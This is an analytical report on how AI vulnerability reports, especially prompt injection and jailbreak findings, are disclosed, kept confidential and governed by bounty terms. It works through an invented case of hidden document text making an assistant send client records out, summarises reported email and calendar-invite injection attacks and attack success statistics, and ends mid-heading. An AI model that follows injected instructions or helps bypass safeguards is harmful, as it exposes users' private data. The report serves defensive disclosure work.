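# Confidential handling of AI vulnerability reports, customer contracts and trade secrets

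## What an AI vulnerability is and who is involved in a report

An AI vulnerability is a condition in an AI system that someone could use to cause harm or to break the system's security or safety policy. Academic researchers, security firms and ordinary users find many of these vulnerabilities and usually report them to the company that supplies the system. The company then has to decide who else may know, how soon, and in how much detail. Companies generally want to keep early reports confidential, because publishing a weakness can show attackers how to exploit it. Their contracts with business customers and their wish to protect trade secrets (information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect) also limit what they can disclose. But the company's customers, rival developers whose models have the same weakness, and public authorities may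 need the information to protect themselves or others.

Computer security has dealt with this conflict for some thirty years, and most of the vocabulary and procedures come from that field. AI companies have adopted them unevenly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for vulnerability reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

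### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an open-source system for reporting AI flaws, defines four terms. *Flaw* is the broadest and covers any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A flaw does not require an attacker. An *incident* is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* share the same core definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The choice between them depends mostly on profession, with safety engineers using *hazard* and security people using *vulnerability*.

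The definitions do not separate hazards from vulnerabilities, so the reporting form includes a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. A chatbot that invents a refund policy is a hazard, because a customer can lose money without anyone attacking it. If a stranger can trick the chatbot into revealing another person's address, it has a vulnerability. Another question is whether the flaw has already caused harm, which would make the matter an incident as well. The last is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime.

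Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, in *Position*, take their definition of an incident from cybersecurity, where it includes events that only potentially endanger a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A researcher's successful test can count as an incident under this definition, but normally would not under the FLARE-AI definition, because nobody has been harmed. The difference matters when a contract or statute imposes a duty that applies to an "incident".

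People also disagree about which AI weaknesses count as vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues found that where vendors' policies addressed AI, model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope 90% of the time and prompt injection (smuggling instructions into the text a model reads) 71% of the time. Jailbreaking, or safeguard bypass, in which a user gets a model to give output that its safeguards should block, was in scope only 27% of the time. They describe two views. One treats AI vulnerabilities as special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data rather than code that a programmer wrote. The other considers only the outcome, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whatever the mechanism. The outcome view is the better guide to whether a company should accept a report, though the mechanism matters later, when the company tries to fix the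 problem.

In this report, an AI vulnerability is a weakness in how a model responds to its input. A bug that an AI tool finds in a web browser doesn't count, because the weakness is in the browser, and its maker can patch it like any other bug. Some weaknesses in AI products are also ordinary software bugs. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point to reports on TensorFlow and PyTorch, two software libraries that developers use to build models. The established procedures handle such bugs well enough, but they are harder to apply to weaknesses in how a model responds.

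### An invented case

The following case is invented, numbers included.

A developer trains a language model and sells a support assistant built on it to 400 business customers, who use it to answer questions from their own clients. The developer runs the assistant on its own servers. Thirty of the businesses use a connector that gives the assistant access to their client records. A security researcher discovers that hidden text in a document can make the assistant send those records to an outsider. The attack works in 60% of attempts, and the vulnerability also affects a second developer's model. The researcher reports it to the first developer on day 0. At that point nobody knows of a real theft, so there is a vulnerability but, as far as anyone can tell, no incident. On day 12 the developer adds a filter that cuts the attack's success rate to 8%, and on day 75 a redesign removes the vulnerability.

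In what security researchers call indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later read. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* (2026) describes how the security firm Radware got ChatGPT, when connected to a user's email account, to follow hidden text in a message and send data out. Another firm, Miggo Security, used a calendar invitation to obtain private meeting details through Google's Gemini, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026).

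### Coordinated disclosure and its parties

The usual procedure for such a report is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling the supplier first and publishing after a fix or an agreed time. The standard short account is *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures for many years. CERT/CC describes the aim as reducing adversaries' advantage while a remedy is on the way. The participants keep asking what they should do with what they know, who else needs to know it and when, until there is nothing more to do and nobody else to tell.

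The process runs roughly as follows.

1. **Discovery.** The finder identifies the vulnerability.
2. **Reporting.** The finder writes it up and sends it to the supplier, or to a coordinator if the supplier is hard to reach or several suppliers are involved.
3. **Validation and prioritisation.** The supplier checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against its other work.
4. **Remediation.** The supplier prepares a patch or some other remedy, and the finder confirms that it works.
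5. **Public awareness.** The parties publish an advisory. Until then they may be under an embargo, an agreement not to publish, whose proper length is a dispute of its own.
6. **Deployment.** Whoever runs the affected systems applies the remedy.

CERT/CC's "vendor" corresponds to the developer in the invented case, and the rest of the cast looks like this:

| Party | Part in the process | In the invented case |
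|---|---|---|
| Finder | Discovers the vulnerability and usually reports it | The security researcher |
| Developer | Trains and supplies the model, validates the report, prepares the remedy | The assistant's supplier; separately, the second developer |
| Deployer | Builds a product or service on the model, applies remedies on its side | The 400 businesses, which run their support services on the assistant |
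| Customer | Buys from a supplier under a contract | The same 400 businesses, 30 of them exposed |
| Coordinator | Neutral body that passes reports between the parties | None at first; CERT/CC could take the role |
| Authority | Public body that receives reports, in some cases under a legal duty | A cybersecurity agency or regulator |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. CERT/CC gives the example of a cloud provider that is both vendor and deployer. The developer here is also both, since it runs the assistant itself.

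In CERT/CC's diagram of the disclosure process, the finder and the vendor are always involved, while coordinators and deployers are only "sometimes included" before publication. By default, a business customer therefore gets the advisory when everyone else does. The people whose records are at stake have no separate role and are part of the general public. This is often tolerable for ordinary software because the advisory usually comes with a patch, but it is harder to defend when the patch is incomplete.

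### What is different about AI

Programmers can permanently fix many software vulnerabilities. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker enters database commands where a website expects a name or an address, and the database runs them. A properly written query prevents this by keeping commands separate from data. Language models have no equivalent fix, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model processes the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one run of text and predicts what comes next, without reliably separating instructions from data. He concluded that prompt injection may never go away completely and that organisations should plan for the remaining risk.

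The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reached a similar view in older work on machine learning generally. It found that patches often fix only part of a vulnerability, and do so at significant expense or with a loss of performance. It told the security community to expect slower and imperfect fixes. It also expected responsibility to shift from vendors towards users and their security teams, who would have to decide whether to accept a system that its maker could not fully secure.

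More recent measurements support the first half of this better than the second. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a 2026 paper on systems in which several AI agents work together, reports that combining four defences cut the success rate of injection attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. This partial fix added less than 5% to the running time, so the performance penalty can be small. The newest models also resist injection much better than older ones. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. In a more general test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. "Never fixable" is therefore too strong a claim about a particular product, although the browser result cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried yet.

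The invented case includes both kinds of remedy. The filter of day 12 is a mitigation, which lowers the risk but leaves the vulnerability in place. The redesign of day 75 follows David C's recommendation to limit what the system can do, regardless of what the model has read. If an assistant loses access to customer records while it handles a stranger's document, the hidden text may still fool the model, but the model can't reach the records.

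The percentages in the case point to another difference, which is that a model has no clear exploited and non-exploited state, as Cattell and colleagues put it, and the same attack may work one day and fail the next. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured how often attacks succeeded in a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same models, some failed. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew what action they had to bring about, so the rates are an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real attackers succeed.

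A low success rate per try can still mean a high risk overall. If an attacker sends one document to each of the 30 exposed businesses after the filter is in place, the expected number of leaks is 30 × 0.08 = 2.4, down from 18 before the filter. If the tries are independent, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92%. However, assuming independence can overstate the attacker's chances. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without added safeguards, and that the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent tries at 17.8% would have made success practically certain within about thirty, so some set-ups evidently resist no matter how often the attacker tries. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. An 8% success rate is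 therefore hard to interpret without knowing the product, the number of tries and which safeguards were switched on.

Validation gets harder for the same reason. The developer has to know which version of the model the finder used and through which product, yet Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. With safeguard bypasses, people can also disagree about whether the output was dangerous, whereas a crash in ordinary software seldom leaves room for that kind of argument. SecurityWeek covered a 2026 dispute over a claimed bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in which the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

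Attacks that work on one developer's model can also work on another's. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Other developers therefore most need to hear about attacks that beat a well-defended model. Given this evidence, CSET's finding that attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle, and more useful as warnings than as practical threats, is out of date. Reports nevertheless tend to stay with whoever first receives them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (2026) notes that finders often tell a single vendor, even though dozens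 of products may rest on the same technology.

It can also be unclear whose vulnerability it is. Bieringer and colleagues list polluted training data, reused model weights and faulty code among the possible causes, and they think it may sometimes be impossible to prove the exact cause. In the invented case, the developer controls the model, which follows the hidden text, and the connector, which gives the model access to data that can be stolen. Each of the 30 businesses controls whether it uses the connector, and all of them chose to.

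Finally, the supplier often runs the system. With installed software, a maker has to tell its customers about a patch, or they will not install it. A developer that hosts its own model can change it overnight for everyone, and Cattell and colleagues observe that users cannot see which version they are on and cannot reproduce the problem once it is gone. This speeds up fixes, since the filter of day 12 protects all 30 businesses without any work on their part, but it also removes the practical need to tell them anything. OpenAI fixed the ZombieAgent problem in December 2025 without giving details of the fix, TechRadar reported. The shift of responsibility that CSET predicted is hard to reconcile with this arrangement, because between day 12 and day 75 a business could switch off the connector, keep sensitive records out of its reach or check its logs for signs of theft only if the developer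 has told it that there is a reason to.

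## Deciding how long to keep a report confidential

On day 12 of the invented case, the developer has a filter that stops most attacks, and the redesign is still nine weeks away. The developer can stay silent until then, warn the 30 businesses that use the connector, or publish. Technology companies have long argued that a supplier in this position should tell as few people as possible, but they were writing mostly about ordinary software, where a patch usually fixes the problem.

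### The companies' case

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Balancing risk* sets out the argument most fully. The Accord, an alliance of technology companies, opposes provisions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and a 2023 US bill that would make suppliers report unpatched vulnerabilities to government agencies. Its main concern is that anyone who learns of an unpatched vulnerability may leak it, knowingly or not. It therefore argues that few people should know about a vulnerability, however severe, until the product is fixed.

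The more organisations that hear of a vulnerability, the more likely it is to leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 26% with 30 organisations (1 − 0.99³⁰) and about 98% with 400.

The Accord's other arguments concern reporting to governments. The agencies that receive reports may belong to states that also attack computer systems, and could use an unpatched vulnerability themselves. If one country adopts a reporting rule, others will follow, including some that are worse at keeping secrets. Reporting also takes staff away from fixing the vulnerability, and the Accord says that no agency can help develop the patch. Researchers may also be less willing to approach a supplier if they know it has to pass their findings to a government.

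The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that listed companies disclose material cyber incidents within four business days. BSA (2022), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, asked the SEC to confirm that the rule did not cover vulnerabilities, because some take months to patch and early publication would help attackers. BSA also objected to the deadline for incidents. It argued that an intruder who reads that the company has noticed the break-in may steal or destroy data faster, and that agencies may hold back intelligence from a company that soon has to publish it.

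Disclosure would burden the members of both organisations, so their arguments need checking, but both make concessions. The Accord wants suppliers to inform customers appropriately, and accepts sharing information privately, before a fix is available, with trusted parties who can help reduce the risk. BSA complained that under the SEC's rule, investors could learn of an incident before the customers it harmed. It conceded that a loss of investor confidence would not justify a delay. Its draft exception would require a company to expect substantial harm from disclosure, record its reliance on the exception and review it regularly. These arguments are against publication and compulsory reports to government, so they give the developer little reason to keep the 30 businesses uninformed.

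### What changes when the fix is partial

The argument about leaks applies to AI vulnerabilities at least as strongly. The attack in the invented case is hidden text that anyone can copy into a document without understanding why it works. The worry about governments also applies, since an intelligence service would have obvious uses for access to 30 businesses' client records. The worry about imitation applies too, because it depends on legislatures and has little to do with the product.

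The argument about staff weakens over time. In the first days, the engineers who could explain the vulnerability to an agency are probably also the ones trying to reproduce it. By day 12 they know what the attack does and how often it gets past the filter, and a useful warning to customers can be one paragraph long.

The Accord would limit who knows about a vulnerability until it is fixed, while BSA describes an industry practice of strict confidence until mitigations are publicly available. For ordinary software, a patch usually meets both conditions at once. In the invented case, the filter mitigates the vulnerability 63 days before the redesign fixes it. David C thinks prompt injection in general may never be completely fixed, in which case the Accord's condition would justify permanent secrecy.

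OpenAI's policy for reports about its own systems permits either reading. OpenAI keeps a vulnerability non-public until "a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place" and then agrees a disclosure timeline with the finder. Under that wording, a developer would have to start that conversation on day 12 if it considered an 8% success rate sufficient, but could otherwise wait until day 75. Either way, it would be judging its own work. Setting the acceptable success rate before any report arrives would remove some of that discretion. OpenAI also generally does not reserve a CVE ID, the number under which public databases list a vulnerability, for problems on its own servers. A weakness in a hosted assistant can therefore appear and be fixed without an entry that customers could look up.

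### How long a secret lasts

Keeping a report confidential protects customers only until attackers find the vulnerability themselves. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argues that AI has made this period much shorter, and The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recounts his three examples, all from ordinary software. In April 2026 he reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online store for nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another test he downloaded the published changes from security patches for React, a framework for building websites. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced engineers days.

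His last example is a failed embargo. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a vulnerability called Dirty Frag confidential for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of vulnerability published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed active attacks within 24 hours.

Anand chose these cases to make a point, and three cases are too few to estimate a rate. Dirty Frag also came a week after another team published Copy Fail, a serious Linux flaw that an AI scan had found in an hour, so many people were presumably searching the same code. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate vulnerability reports as in 2023, though some of the increase may reflect more reports overall. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*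 describes two critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The security firm Calif found one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

None of these figures measures how often people rediscover weaknesses in AI models, where rediscovery works somewhat differently. When a developer adds a filter to a model on its own servers, attackers have no patch to study and can see only that some attacks have stopped working, so Anand's 30-minute exploit is a poor guide to what happens after day 12. But attackers need no source code to look for this kind of weakness, and attacks can carry over between models, as Dziemian and colleagues found. Someone testing only the second developer's model could therefore find the same hidden text. A developer that assumes nobody else will find it in nine weeks is taking a considerable risk with its customers' data.

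### Who loses by not knowing

The 30 businesses can reduce their own risk only if they know about it. The PHP case shows how suppliers can use an early warning. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a procedure OpenAI proposed afterwards, which gives some organisations a head start while the fix is still confidential. For example, a hosting provider might test a mitigation while a security vendor writes rules to block malicious traffic. Organisations qualify based on their protective role, the time they need and their ability to handle sensitive information, and each gets only the detail its job requires.

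By those criteria, the 30 businesses should hear about the vulnerability early, since each controls a switch that stops the attack. They don't need the hidden text. But OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability, and it has asked for advice on how to weigh the benefits of telling many parties early against the risk of leaks.

Other developers also lose when a company keeps quiet about a vulnerability it has fixed. Venables (2024), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, describes how a Google Cloud team found and fixed vulnerabilities in Vertex AI, the company's platform for building and running AI models. The team then found similar vulnerabilities in the system that another large cloud provider's customers use to tune models, and reported them. Venables, then Google Cloud's chief information security officer, concluded that the same faults are more likely to survive elsewhere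 when companies stay silent after a fix.

His argument covers vulnerabilities the company has already fixed, when publication would do its own customers little harm. It doesn't settle what the developer should do on day 12. But the second developer's customers have been exposed since day 0 and have no filter, so waiting for the redesign would leave them unprotected for another nine weeks.

### Disclosure deadlines

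A finder who sets a deadline limits how long a supplier can keep a report confidential. The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. From 2021 it gave suppliers 90 days to fix a vulnerability, plus 30 days for users to install the patch. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the extra 30 days were ending because attackers can now work out a vulnerability from its patch almost at once. Project Zero publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and will cut that period to 60 days and then to 30.

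Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduced the company's 90-day period to 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest. Anthropic explained that the old period was based on the assumptions that fixes moved at human speed and that rediscovery was unlikely. It no longer believes either, and reports seeing more rediscovery, though it gives no figure.

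By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines open-ended by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex bugs that would take longer to resolve. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the supplier's consent, but may publish without it if, for instance, the supplier does not respond or fails to act diligently.

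| Finder | Usual time before publication | If attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days if severity is high or critical, otherwise 45 | 7 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed period | May publish without consent |

These policies cover vulnerabilities that the three organisations find in other parties' software. They do not set a deadline for Anthropic or OpenAI when an outsider reports a weakness in Claude or ChatGPT. Infosecurity Magazine also notes that Anthropic's change does not generally apply to bugs that outside researchers report to the company. This gap is awkward because, if a bug that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found elsewhere, a slow fix puts customers at risk whether it comes from a software maintainer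 or an AI developer. Google partly addresses this for its own products by automatically publishing reports that earn a reward of $10,000 or more, starting with those submitted in December 2026. But it publishes them at least 30 days after the fix, so the rule does not lead to publication of vulnerabilities that remain unfixed.

Shorter deadlines also have critics. Suppliers told Project Zero that an abrupt cut would expose users to unfixed vulnerabilities. They also expected engineers to prioritize bugs with deadlines over worse bugs without them, and some companies to stop trying to meet deadlines they considered impossible. Project Zero responded by phasing in its reductions. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears that software maintainers will "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. ITPro also cites a count of 100,000 vulnerabilities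 discovered in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

A fixed deadline for AI models would again run into the problem of the partial fix. Anthropic makes an exception for flaws that take a long time to repair, such as those that require a change to a technical specification, and agrees a timeline with the supplier instead. Many weaknesses in how models respond to input would probably qualify. The deadline would then be most flexible where customers wait longest for a fix, and they might not learn of the flaw in the meantime unless the supplier had to warn them. Project Zero is stricter and has granted five exceptions in 12 years, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

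### Comparing silence, private notice and publication

We can use the invented case to compare the developer's options on day 12. Assume that attackers make 100 attempts a week against the assistant while they don't know about the vulnerability, using hidden text that sometimes triggers it by chance, and 1,000 a week once they do. Of these attempts, 8% succeed. Any notice, private or public, leads 80% of the exposed businesses to switch off the connector, which stops 80% of the successful attacks. Public notice also tells attackers about the vulnerability.

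| Choice | Successes a week if attackers do not know | Successes a week if attackers know |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 100 × 0.08 = 8 | 1,000 × 0.08 = 80 |
| Private notice | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 80 × 0.2 = 16 |
| Publication | Does not arise | 80 × 0.2 = 16 |

Keeping the report confidential results in 8 successful attacks if attackers have not rediscovered the vulnerability, and 80 if they have. Publishing it results in 16 in either case. Let *p* be the probability that attackers have rediscovered the vulnerability in a given week. The expected number of successful attacks if the report stays confidential is 8(1 − *p*) + 80*p*, or 8 + 72*p*. This exceeds 16 when *p* is above about 11%, at which point publication is the better choice.

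The vulnerability has to stay secret for the nine weeks until the redesign, and the risk of discovery accumulates. If attackers have the same chance of finding it each week and exploit it from that week on, a weekly chance of about 2.4% is enough to make immediate publication better than staying silent for all nine weeks. That corresponds to a 19% chance that they find it before the redesign.

Private notice costs 1.6 + 14.4*p*, which is always a fifth of the cost of silence. It also costs less than publication, unless attackers are certain to know already, in which case the two costs are equal. On these assumptions, the developer should write to the 30 businesses on day 12.

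The risk of a leak weakens this conclusion but does not necessarily reverse it. At the 1% chance of a leak per recipient used earlier, a notice to 30 businesses has a 26% chance of leaking. If the vulnerability cannot be rediscovered any other way, the expected number of successes is about 5.3 a week, still below the 8 expected under silence. Silence would be better only if the chance of a leak exceeded 44%. A notice to all 400 customers would almost certainly leak and lead to about 15.7 expected successes a week, nearly as many as publication, and 370 of those customers have no connector to switch off. The developer should therefore warn only the businesses that can act on the warning.

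Failing to reach some of the businesses does more damage. If the notice reaches only 15 of the 30, 12 switch the connector off and 18 remain exposed. Successful attacks then rise to 4.8 a week, or 48 once attackers know about the vulnerability. In that case, publication is the better choice when *p* is above about 26%, provided it reaches everyone. A company that sells through resellers is more likely to miss customers than the developer here, which runs the assistant itself and can see who uses the connector.

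Several of the assumptions favour disclosure. Attackers who do not know the vulnerability would probably succeed less than 8% of the time. If they never succeeded, silence would do no harm until rediscovery, and the threshold for publication would rise from 11% to 20%. A private notice with a 26% chance of leaking would then be worse than silence unless the chance of rediscovery exceeded about 6%. Customers' response matters even more. If only half of them switched the connector off after publication, 40 attacks a week would succeed and the threshold would be 44%. If 90% switched it off, publication would never be worse than silence.

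The developer might also plan to stay silent and warn customers as soon as it sees an attack. If it could detect rediscovery at once, this plan would allow 8 + 8*p successful attacks a week, which is fewer than publication would allow unless attackers already know about the vulnerability. This is a good argument against publishing too early, since nobody can withdraw a publication. Private notice on day 12 would still allow fewer attacks, and assuming immediate detection is optimistic because a successful attack can look like an assistant sending an ordinary document.

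A vulnerability's severity does not affect the 11% threshold. If each successful attack does ten times as much harm, the harm from silence and the harm from publication both rise tenfold. This supports Silvanovich, who argues that severity is a poor basis for disclosure decisions because it does not change how likely attackers are to find a bug. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious vulnerabilities is still a reasonable way to decide which fixes come first.

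The figures leave out two groups. Twenty-four businesses would lose the use of the connector for up to nine weeks, which could be expensive, and some might prefer to accept the risk if they knew about it. The second developer's customers would not benefit from a private notice sent only to the first developer's customers. Publication would warn them, but it would also expose them to attackers who knew about the vulnerability before their supplier had even a filter.

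### When everyone is a customer

Private notice requires a list of people to notify, and no such list exists for the cryptography that protects the internet. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not AI vulnerabilities, but the companies had to make the same decision about secrecy, and no patch was available.

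They reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of discovery, but they have published the remedy, a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. They see no immediate threat to the public.

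The case for secrecy is strong here because replacing cryptography takes far longer than switching off a connector, and a published method could help attackers against every system that still used the old cryptography. But the secret may not last until every system has been updated, since two companies found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

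Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, had addressed this the day before. Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer and a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. She supports responsible disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond, but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, the New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The joint statement cites Goldwasser in defence of continuing. By the same reasoning, withholding a method gives the migration more time only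 until someone else finds it.

Telling people that a weakness exists while withholding the details causes problems of its own. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a different set of results, on lattice problems, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*, describes ten days of rumours before publication showed that the results did not break any deployed standard in practice. One of the people briefed posted a hash of the paper's title, a string computed from the title that should reveal nothing about it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts that another person used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The official warnings about the undisclosed weaknesses came two days after the lattice papers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week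 of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

Well-informed companies can also reveal clues about a vulnerability through their response to a warning. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, notes that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography, the day after the NSA's notice. An attacker could take that as a hint about where to look. Defenders can hardly act on a warning without giving such hints, which is a reason to have the remedy ready before the warning goes out.

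Anthropic has been more open when little was at stake. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The work did not affect any production system. HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme from the US standards process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. It is sensible to publish an attack on a scheme that nobody relies on while withholding one that could threaten working systems.

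Withholding the discovery timelines is harder to defend, because an attacker could do much less with a date than with a method. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported or how far apart the two discoveries were. The gap between the discoveries would be useful evidence about how long such secrets last. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord itself suggests that governments could ask for such timelines after the event.

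## Setting confidentiality terms for the person who reports

The developer doesn't control who knows about the vulnerability, although the comparison of silence, private notice and publication assumed it did. The researcher in the invented case has known since day 0, and has no duty to keep the vulnerability secret until the redesign unless they agreed to. Companies usually set these terms in advance, in the rules of their reporting channel.

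### The choices behind a reporting channel

The company first decides which products and kinds of weakness its reporting channel covers. It also decides what finders must keep confidential, whether it will pay them, and whether it will offer a safe harbour, a promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Finally, it decides whether finders need permission to publish, and from what date they may publish without it. If the rules require permission and set no date, the company can block publication indefinitely.

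A public disclosure policy lets anyone report and usually offers credit and some legal protection, but no money. A bug bounty pays for valid reports, so the company can enforce its rules by refusing to pay anyone who breaks them. In an invitation-only programme, the company selects the finders and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before they start. In return, they may get access that outsiders lack. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), for example, accepted testers get free use of a model with the company's latest safeguards and a set of harmful biological questions to try on it. Some secrecy is reasonable there because the company is sharing its own confidential material, but that doesn't settle whether the finder's discovery should also stay secret.

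### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies separate safeguard bypasses from ordinary security bugs and reserve their strictest terms for bypasses that could help someone make a biological weapon. They look for "universal" bypasses, which work across a wide range of harmful questions.

| Programme | Open to | Accepts | Reward | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security bounty | Public | Weaknesses in infrastructure and code | Yes | After written confirmation |
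| Anthropic, cyber bypass channel | Public | Bypasses of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal bypasses on biological questions | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, security bounty | Public | Security weaknesses, not model behaviour | Yes | After authorisation, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days |
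| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | Accepted applicants | Universal bypasses on biological questions | Up to $50,000 | An NDA covers the findings |

Participants in Anthropic's invitation-only programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it. They may not disclose any bypasses "(even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent from Anthropic". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) states, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." A finder whose report went unanswered therefore could not show anyone the correspondence. That round offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal bypass and smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion, so the second person to succeed was bound by the same NDA with no assurance of payment. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward, but participants still have to sign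 an NDA.

The public security bounties are more open, though they also leave the timing to the company. Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to tell nobody about a vulnerability "until you have received written confirmation from us", and sets no date for that confirmation. OpenAI tells finders to "keep vulnerability details confidential until authorized for release by OpenAI's security team". It aims to give that authorization within 90 days, but a finder who has heard nothing by then still lacks permission.

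Anthropic's public rules give researchers more freedom with other companies' products. Researchers may report similar vulnerabilities in those products, and Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports. Under a rule like this, the researcher in the invented case could try the hidden text on the second developer's model and immediately report the result to that developer.

The security bounties exclude most problems with model behaviour, but in March OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers that kind of attack. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and leak sensitive information, provided they work at least 50% of the time. With a 60% success rate on day 0, the attack would qualify. Someone who got past the day-12 filter in 8% of attempts would not, even though that rate still leaves the 30 exposed businesses at risk. A minimum success rate keeps staff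 from investigating flukes, but it also excludes reports that would show a company how well its partial fix is working.

Anthropic's channel for cyber bypasses is the exception among the bypass programmes. Under the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, anyone may submit without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing, and tell other affected developers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported bypasses himself. They attribute the openness to political pressure, because Anthropic set up the channel after a reported bypass had led the US government to suspend access to Fable 5. The subject may also explain some of it, since defenders can patch the software holes that a bypass helps a model find, and there is no comparable patch for a pathogen.

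### What 264 vendors accept

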